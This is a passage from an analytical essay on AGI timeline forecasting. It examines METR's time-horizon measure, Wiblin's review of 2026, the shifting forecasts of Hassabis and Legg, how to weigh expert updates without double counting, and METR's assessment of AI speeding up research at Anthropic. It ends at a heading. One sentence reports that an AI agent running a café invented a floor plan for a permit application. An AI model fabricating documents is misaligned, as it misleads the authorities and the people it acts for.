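The reasons in the table also overlap. The re-estimated doubling time already reflects the new instrument and the new models, so treating all three as separate reasons counts some of the evidence more than once. Opus 4.6 appears both as a data point and as the reason for the lower requirement.

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much each change matters. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, an 80% horizon of one year is about 10.7 doublings away and one of three years is about 12.3. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach each horizon.

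| 80% horizon needed for AC | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 59 months | 43 months |

The faster doubling time brings AC forward by 16 to 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by six to nine. The actual AI Futures model gives earlier dates because it lets growth speed up, so only the relative sizes of these shifts are useful here. They suggest that most of the change came from the doubling time, which an outsider can check. Lifland's revision also suggests this, because his median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's even though the update mentions no change to his requirement.

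Kokotajlo's judgement about Opus 4.6 could be sound. If a model with a 70-minute horizon turned out more useful than he had expected, then a shorter horizon may be enough for AC. But he hadn't published what he expected a model at that level to do, so nobody can say how disappointing Opus 4.6 would have had to be for him to raise the requirement to five years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated AI research even sooner than they themselves did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in its favour. This correctly applies conservation of expected evidence. But these researchers already held this view, so a forecaster who had accounted for it learns only that they haven't changed their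 minds.

### The limits of the time horizon

The AI Futures forecasters call METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. Its main weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. No task takes more than 30 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. *How to game the METR plot* criticised the earlier version for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing.

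A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. About 15% of the set is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects noise in the measure.

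The curve also matters. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls with the task's length according to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. The formula makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible, but models do sometimes fail them. To accommodate those failures, the fit flattens the whole curve, so that it crosses 50% later. METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

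Task lengths are uncertain too. Most individual attempts by skilled people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in the set are probably there partly because METR overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by around 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

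These errors have a modest effect on forecast dates. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, as the private tasks do, removes about three quarters of a doubling, which is three months at Kokotajlo's rate. An error in the doubling time matters more because it repeats with every doubling. The difference between doubling times of 165 and 131 days adds up to more than a year over 12 doublings. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the measure's main authors, accordingly defends the long-run slope and warns against reading much into any one model's score. The slope since 2024 is less certain because it depends on long tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long those tasks take humans.

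A 50% success threshold is easier to measure than a higher one, but less useful to employers. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% time horizon. The choice of threshold can also change whether progress seems to be accelerating. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% and on it or slightly below at 80%.

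Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to METR, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Even if we could forecast the coding horizon perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much of a research job it covers. The AI Futures model also has a parameter for how fast the horizon's growth will speed up. Depending on its value, the forecast for AC can fall anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. None of the four reasons for the April update addressed this parameter.

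By May, the task set could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next large model, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks is hard. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that timing people on the existing tasks had taken several researcher-years, and that most jobs longer than 16 hours are not fully self-contained.

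### Wiblin's seven exhibits

On 3 July 2026, Wiblin recorded his review of the year's evidence. He asked how each of seven developments should change a forecast.

| Development | Effect on his timeline |
|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted | Sooner |
| The time horizon continued to double about every four months | None, because he expected it |
| Mythos jumped ahead of the trend, after which progress returned to its earlier rate | Sooner |
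| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Sooner |
| AI still struggled to run a business | Later |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture | Ambiguous |
| Letting models think for longer turned out to cost less than he had believed | Sooner |

His fifth and final reason for an earlier date is that useful agents arrived about a year before he would have guessed.

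In May, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $47 billion. If its revenue had kept growing at the rate of the previous five and a half months, it would have multiplied by 85 in a year. Renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December, although computing normally gets about 30% cheaper each year.

Part of the acceleration in the industry's combined revenue, however, comes from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of the total. Todd pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up. Anthropic's growth did accelerate in early 2026, but Todd doubted it could last because there weren't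 enough chips. As in 2025, revenue growth is better evidence that AI is useful than that AGI is close.

Mythos looked more like a direct sign of acceleration. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it showed about six months of progress in three. Todd, writing soon after its release, favoured chance or an unusually large training run as the explanation over AI having made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Estimates that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos on the industry's trend, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors.

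Todd also listed signs to watch for, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above the trend too. Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos's successor, and Wiblin found that progress between the two models had returned to the earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos in their research. This is consistent with Mythos being a one-time gain from a bigger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. Wiblin stressed that two data points aren't enough to be sure. He still sees Mythos as evidence for an earlier date, because it arrived about three months ahead of schedule and companies will probably train more such models.

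Anthropic reported that Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where the company's researchers had taken a wrong one. That figure depended heavily on which cases were selected, since it fell to 20% where the researchers thought they had chosen well. Both figures also relied on AI models to judge which direction was better. Wiblin accepted that AI was speeding up the work but thought the evidence came mostly from coding, a shrinking share of what researchers do. METR revisited how much AI speeds up AI research in a November 2026 report.

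His only major reason for a later date was that AI agents had done poorly at running businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. In a simulated vending-machine business, the amount the best models finished with had risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000 within a year, but the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

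The café's losses may not justify much of an update. Most new cafés fail under human managers, and few people with short timelines would have predicted a profit in mid-2026. If a loss was 90% likely in the fast world and 98% likely in the slow one, it barely changes the odds between them. A profit would have been five times as likely in the fast world and would have justified a large update. Wiblin says a shop that made a profit and competed with human managers would be a really big update for him. He would most like to know whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, and no existing test measures both on the same scale.

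The mathematical result concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about this problem. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to refute it, and the proof required a tedious argument with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin couldn't tell how impressed to be because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used on other open problems without success. One success in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence than one in ten thousand. He also already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so the result could do little to change his forecast.

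For the same reason, the time horizon's growth did not change his forecast. But the figures for the newest models are too imprecise to show that growth stayed on trend. When a model's horizon is above the range METR can measure reliably, the result is compatible with both steady growth and acceleration, so the growth may have seemed unsurprising partly because of the test's limits.

### How Wiblin arrived at one year

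In January, Wiblin had said that fully automated AI research would shock him in 2027, was imaginable in 2028 and began to feel plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each description about a year earlier: 2026 would be shocking, 2027 was imaginable and 2028 felt plausible. He concluded that his timeline to AGI had shortened by about a year, but he did not calculate the effect of each development. If he assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, the six months that had passed without it would by themselves have moved his median date up to half a year later, so the evidence may have moved it as much as eighteen months earlier.

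The five reasons for an earlier date outweigh the one for a later date by less than the count suggests. Useful agents, rising revenue and faster research at Anthropic largely result from coding agents that work. Suppose each is 1.5 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds of the fast world by about 3.4, but if the last two follow almost automatically from the first, the correct factor is close to 1.5. The lower cost of thinking only undoes an update he made in January. A shift of about a year seems reasonable on this evidence, and a much larger one would have been hard to defend.

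Wiblin adds that a one-year shift is fairly typical of the people he reads, though their views are hardly independent of his. The Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI system moved by a similar amount.

### Christiano's remark and the case for longer timelines

Wiblin closes his case for shorter timelines with a March 2026 statement by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance in the US government and was writing in a personal capacity. Christiano wrote that "we are now around the 90th percentile" of his AI timelines from 2021, and that the same was true of his timelines from 2019. He seems to mean that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had considered likely. The phrase could also mean that he had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2026, but he goes on to say that a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon, which would be an odd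 thing to say if AGI were arriving much later than he had expected.

On the first reading, this kind of report is useful because it compares events with a forecast the person already held and shows why he had to revise it. If someone gives equal weight to ten possible speeds of progress and actual progress matches the fastest, he should mostly abandon the slower ones as descriptions of the past five years. He would still have to judge separately whether that speed will continue.

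Christiano also said that strong quantitative indicators no longer ruled out transformative AI arriving soon, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Neither claim means that transformative AI is likely to arrive that soon. When a test runs out of hard tasks, forecasters lose a reason to be confident that AGI is distant, so they should broaden their distributions. They should assign some probability to the next few years, but the same trends are also consistent with many slower futures.

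Wiblin agrees with Christiano and still sees a very real chance that the transition will take until the mid-2030s, mainly because of four open questions. Nobody knows how many of a researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might need the insight of the best scientists, or it might only need to be fast, numerous and adequate at most of the job. Current models may also lack something essential that today's training methods can't easily supply, such as the ability to learn from few examples or produce original ideas.

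It is as unclear as it was in 2025 how much RL on coding improves AI at work without checkable answers. If it helps only a little, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at managing a research programme. Wiblin suspects that the companies know more than they have published.

Even fully automating AI research might not speed it up by much, because companies would still need chips for experiments and the remaining problems get harder. One researcher told Wiblin that parts of his doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet better tools had only kept the field advancing at a roughly constant rate. Wiblin thinks that replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might double its rate of progress or multiply it by ten or twenty. Two forecasters could agree on all the evidence from 2026 and still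 predict AGI dates many years apart if one expects a doubling and the other a factor of twenty.

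## Lab leaders who bring their dates forward

If AI companies know more about their models than they publish, their leaders may change their forecasts for reasons outsiders can't see. Demis Hassabis has publicly changed his AGI forecast several times. He co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until he recently became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said of AGI in October 2026.

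The quotation comes from Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal profile. The profile also reports, in paraphrase, that earlier in 2026 he thought AGI was three to five years away and that he now expects it within two to three years.

### Hassabis's dates since January 2025

News outlets disagree about his earlier forecasts. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he forecast five to ten years in December 2025, while The Free Press Journal (2026) says the exact trajectory is disputed. Reports from a single summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave three different figures. The New Indian Express's *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) reported five years, and Hindustan Times's *Artificial Generative Intelligence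 may be on horizon in 5-10 years* reported five to ten. Panda's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the only one of the three to quote him directly, gave his words as "maybe in the next five to eight years". He spoke more than once at the summit, so all three may be accurate.

Most of the other forecasts come from interviews. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025) contains the January 2025 forecast. At Google's developer conference that May, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether AGI would come before or after 2030, and he chose just after (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). A June interview appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, quotes the forecasts from Davos in January 2026 and Stanford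 in late May. The December figure is second-hand, but it matches what Hassabis said at Davos a month later.

| When | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| May 2025 | Just after 2030 | About 2031 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
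| January 2026 | "5 to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| February 2026 | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | 2031 to 2034 |
| May 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Within two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's October 2026 range lies inside his January 2025 range, and its midpoint is about three months later. His date moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI did, but it hardly changed over the whole 21 months.

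How far he moved in 2026 is unclear, because a range of years doesn't specify the probability that AGI arrives within it. In June 2025 he gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within the next five to ten years, which could put his median as late as 2035. But the news site techyes reports that a few months before May 2026 he told Bloomberg he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance by 2030. The October forecast is about one to six years earlier, depending on which statement gives his median.

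His definition of AGI may have changed too. He has long described it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. In New Delhi he suggested testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. At Davos he said AGI would also need physical intelligence, and that robotics was still well short of it. The October profile mentions only the cognitive range of the human brain. If he no longer requires physical intelligence, his timeline is shorter partly because the milestone is easier.

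### Shane Legg's 50%

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, is known for not changing his date. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that he predicted 2028 in 2009 and agreed with that prediction in 2012. In an interview from about 2011, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel why he expected AGI around 2028. In December 2025 he again put the chance by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He was still "comfortable" with that figure in September 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

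Keeping the same probability for so long takes a lot of favourable evidence. Suppose Legg's 2011 probability of AGI rose evenly from 10% by 2018 to 50% by 2028. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which ruled out about 40 percentage points. Only 10 of the remaining 60 fell before 2028, so with no other news his forecast for 2028 should have dropped to about 17%. To return to 50%, he needed evidence that multiplied the odds by five, or an easier target.

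The December forecast is for "minimal AGI", which may well be an easier target. It means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg would count a system as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of such tasks and teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

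Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. In December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years, which put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. That range agrees well with Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years, although their headline dates were years apart. By October 2026 their headline dates were close, but Hassabis expected the harder milestone at about the time Legg gave even odds for the easier one. They may now disagree more than they did in December 2025, unless Legg has also shortened the gap he expects between minimal and full AGI.

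Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The report is second-hand, does not quote him and does not specify whether he meant minimal AGI, so it needs confirmation. It presents the change alongside a run of scientific results from the second half of November, but cites nothing from Legg that connects the two. The most prominent result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model. By 27 November, a specialist at MIT had finished a series of technical checks, and the main ones succeeded, but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet accepted the proof.

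Raising a probability from 50% to 65% moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. Even if the report is right, the evidence Legg had seen was less than twice as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2028 as it would be if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

### Counting an event once

As with the surveys of researchers, an expert's change of date is evidence only so far as it reflects something the outsider lacks, either observations or the skill to interpret them. The rules of probability show how to separate the two parts. Call the public event E and the expert's reaction R. The likelihood ratio for both together is

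P(E | fast) / P(E | slow) × P(R | E, fast) / P(R | E, slow).

The first fraction measures the evidence from the event itself. The second compares how likely the expert would be to react this way to the event, once it has happened, in the fast world and in the slow one. If the expert knows only what everyone knows, the second fraction is one, and the reaction adds no evidence.

Suppose a reader gives the fast and slow worlds equal odds and thinks a proof like November's is 1.5 times as likely in the fast one. After the proof, she should give the fast world a 60% chance. Then she hears that Legg, another scientist and a columnist have all shortened their timelines because of the proof. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again for each of them, she reaches 84%, but she has counted the same proof four times.

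Suppose Legg has also seen unreleased models, which are more likely to be impressive in the fast world. She thinks that, given the proof, he would have a 60% chance of raising his forecast in the fast world and a 50% chance in the slow one. If he raises it, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and together with the proof this brings her probability of the fast world to 64%.

A reader can list the public events since the expert's previous forecast and decide how much they should change her own forecast before she looks at the new date. Hassabis gave his reason in May in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026): "We can see agents really happening now". By then anyone could use those agents, and they had already persuaded many programmers and forecasters. If the reader has changed her forecast because of coding agents, she has already taken much of Hassabis's reason into account. The same agents were also a reason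 for Wiblin's revision and the AI Futures Project's.

A reader who can't judge an event for herself should use a specialist's judgement in place of her own rather than combine the two. Few people can tell how surprising a proof about prime numbers is, for example, so a specialist's reaction may be the best guide they have.

An outsider can also count the same evidence twice at different times. If Hassabis shortened his timeline after seeing an unreleased model, an outsider who shortens hers because he did is already updating on that model. When the company releases it and it is as good as he implied, she should change her forecast very little. If a year passes and nothing impressive appears, she should reverse some of the earlier change.

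### Ten experts who make the same mistakes

Several experts moving together looks like stronger evidence than one. How much stronger it is depends on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

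m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation of errors | Ten experts count as | A hundred experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding ninety more experts to the first ten provides almost no new information. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would nearly double the information. An outsider therefore learns much more from finding someone who works from different evidence than from collecting more forecasts from the same circle.

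Nobody knows the right value of *r* for AGI forecasts, because nobody can calculate the errors until AGI arrives. Shared sources are a better guide to it than agreement alone, since experts also agree when they are all correct. Hassabis and Legg co-founded a company, have worked there together for years and presumably see the same unreleased models, so a move by one in October and by the other in November amount to little more than a single observation.

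Experts' errors can become correlated even if everyone begins with separate information. Suppose each expert studies the question alone and reaches the right answer, "early" or "late", two times in three. They then announce their views in turn, each having heard the earlier ones, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own study. If the first two say "early", a third who privately concluded "late" will also say "early", because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that does the same for the same reason.

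This is an information cascade. A listener may hear a hundred experts say "early" when only the first two revealed anything about their own research. Each of those two opinions has a likelihood ratio of two, so together they justify odds of 4:1, or 80%, whereas a hundred independent experts who agreed would make the answer practically certain. One public result stronger than those two opinions can also reverse the whole group's view. Forecasters' abrupt changes of direction in 2025 and 2026 would fit this pattern, but they would also fit a run of real news.

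AI forecasters influence one another, and Cotra and Lifland have both acknowledged that the people around them affected their timelines. But these experts also publish their reasons, so others can check the argument instead of copying the date. A cascade is less likely when people check the reasoning, and the risk is greatest with dates given in interviews without reasons.

### What the speakers want

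Hassabis admits that he chooses some of his language for effect. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He later told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare. He did not say this about his date. On the day of the speech, he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the line and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he was thinking. He could have chosen a dramatic phrase to express a sincere belief.

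He also has political aims that an early date supports. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reported that in July he published an essay that repeated the phrase and proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI. Companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. A government has more reason to set up such a body quickly if AGI is three years away than if it is ten.

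Commercial incentives are harder to interpret, because one can find a motive for almost any date. An early date can help a company attract money and staff, but at Davos Hassabis complained that people were turning AGI into "a marketing term" and said that current systems were nowhere near it. That seems to go against his own interest, but he was answering a question about Sam Altman, who had suggested that AGI might already have gone by, so playing down AI's abilities also undercut a rival's claim.

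A lab leader's forecast is weak evidence if the leader would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose the head of a company would call AGI close 95% of the time if it were close and 90% of the time if it were not. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the same person says that AGI is far away, the ratio is one half, because that statement is twice as likely if AGI is not close. Hassabis has moved his date in both directions, so his forecasts are more informative to outsiders than those of someone who always says "soon".

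### Whether outsiders should defer

The best reason to defer to company insiders is that they see models before anyone else does. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said he had been puzzled that outsiders doubted in 2025 that AI was still improving: "For us internally, we were never questioning that." The strong models that followed suggest he was right. Outsiders can seldom check what insiders know, although METR has had some inside access.

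However, Hassabis's dates got later during the year in which he says nobody at DeepMind had doubts. In February 2026 he was still saying AGI was five to eight years away, well after programmers had begun handing substantial projects to coding agents. If private knowledge determined his forecasts, his dates should have moved closer before public opinion shifted. People who see the next model early also learn little from it about the years that follow. In January he thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and Tom's Guide reports that in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved.

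Seeing a few months ahead matters more when the forecast is shorter. Six months is a small part of a ten-year wait, but a quarter of a two-year wait and a sixth of a three-year one. Insiders' forecasts therefore deserve more weight for the next year or two than for the 2030s, and their short-range predictions can be checked soonest.

Selection is a strong reason to treat lab leaders' dates with caution, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to found or join a company that is trying to build it. In 2009, a year before DeepMind existed, Legg had already predicted 2028, so he can't have got that date from working there. Staff at AI companies would give early dates in a poll even if their work had taught them nothing about timing.

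But selection explains only why insiders' dates are early, not why one insider's date changes. It can't explain why Legg reportedly went from 50% to 65%, because he was the same person before and after. He also held his view before he had a company to promote, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. An outsider can therefore discount insiders' dates for being early and still learn something from changes in them. This also works for bias from commercial stakes, as long as the stakes haven't changed at about the same time.

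Marcus works outside the companies, and he did not change his forecast when Hassabis did. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) contrasted Hassabis's Stanford and Davos forecasts and sided with the Davos one. He accepts the definition of AGI that Hassabis used at Davos and, for the reasons Hassabis gave there, says that AGI won't arrive this decade. Marcus has a different view of the technology from DeepMind's founders and probably makes different errors, so his opinion is worth more than another from inside the company. But he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and if he would have said the same after any plausible year of progress, his unchanged forecast is as uninformative as that of a company head who always says AGI is near.

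Hassabis's argument is more useful than his refusal to move his date, because it refers to abilities that people can test. At Davos, he said that solving a conjecture was much easier than coming up with an important new one, so neither coding agents nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet his definition. He also required new theories of physics, new kinds of art and the physical skill of an athlete. If he explained which of these had come within reach since January, outsiders could check his explanation, which would be much better evidence than the new date.

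## METR's November 2026 report on AI speeding up AI research

Hassabis gave a new date without showing outsiders the evidence behind it. An organisation that had seen a company's internal data and could publish its own conclusions would be a better source, and METR came close to this in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

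Most timelines extrapolate a past rate of progress. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, that rate is too low to predict future progress, and each new model could shorten the time to the next. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and many short timelines depend on it.

### What METR examined

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to tighter security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, Anthropic said in an August risk report that it did not think its models had reached that point, and invited METR to look into the claim.

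According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, and historical data on how efficiently it trained its models. METR also saw staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about fifteen interviews with important staff, on topics agreed with Anthropic beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive matters. Anthropic also withheld relevant information in a few cases.

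The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

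Three unreleased models contribute to METR's estimate. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times acceleration in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes its higher figure to including newer models.

Wiblin's July review had suggested that Mythos was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support that reading but argues that the internal ones rule it out. Three more models on the steeper line do make a single jump less likely, but Anthropic supplied their scores, and outsiders cannot run those models.

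METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If a normal rate for the earlier period would have been 13, the acceleration is only about 1.5 times. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about Anthropic's own trend, but not about whether that trend is a fair baseline.

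However, some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and an estimate for the whole year would be too low for October if the pace was still increasing. AECI has also at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training computation faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the faster trend. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, a share that has grown over time. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

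The attribution to AI is much less certain than the change in the trend. METR could check the trend against scores, but attributing the change to AI requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI, which nobody has observed. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

METR's staff heard that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, although they saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. They found no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But their understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, so they have little confidence in this finding. After the report, a forecaster who expects a bottleneck should consider one somewhat less likely, but should not rule it out.

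### Staff who report working twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In October, those who used its most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort. One person's gain also may not carry over to the company as a whole.

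Suppose an engineer spends 80% of her week writing code and AI makes that part 12 times faster. The other 20% takes as long as before, so her old week's work now takes 0.20 + 0.80/12, or about 27% of a week. She is 3.75 times as productive, but might honestly answer "12" if she thinks only of the coding. If her code waits two days for a free computer to test it, the company's speedup is less than 3.75 times. She may also count work she wouldn't have done by hand, as Karpathy did with his extra projects.

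People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on mature open-source projects, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes in detail. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% more productive.

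Random assignment makes the trial informative. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for easy tasks, and the comparison would have reflected the difficulty of the tasks as well as the effect of AI. The participants knew which tasks allowed AI, but no trial could have hidden that from them.

The developers in the trial worked at about 84% of their usual speed but believed they were at 120%, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size does not by itself explain the 12-fold reports, since dividing 12 by 1.4 leaves more than 8. The trial is stronger evidence that such reports are unreliable than it is for any particular correction, because the error could be far larger when people estimate a large gain than a small one. It also tested early-2025 tools on only a few people, who were working in code they knew well. METR had collected newer data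 on developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the 19% slowdown does not predict how the agents of late 2026 affect developers' speed.

METR was equally doubtful about staff surveys when a company used them to reassure people about risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

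One problem is that "12 times as productive" has no agreed meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. The extra time would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes a fourfold gain, so defined, as very unlikely, but according to its title, timelines would be radically shorter if the claim were true.

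### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

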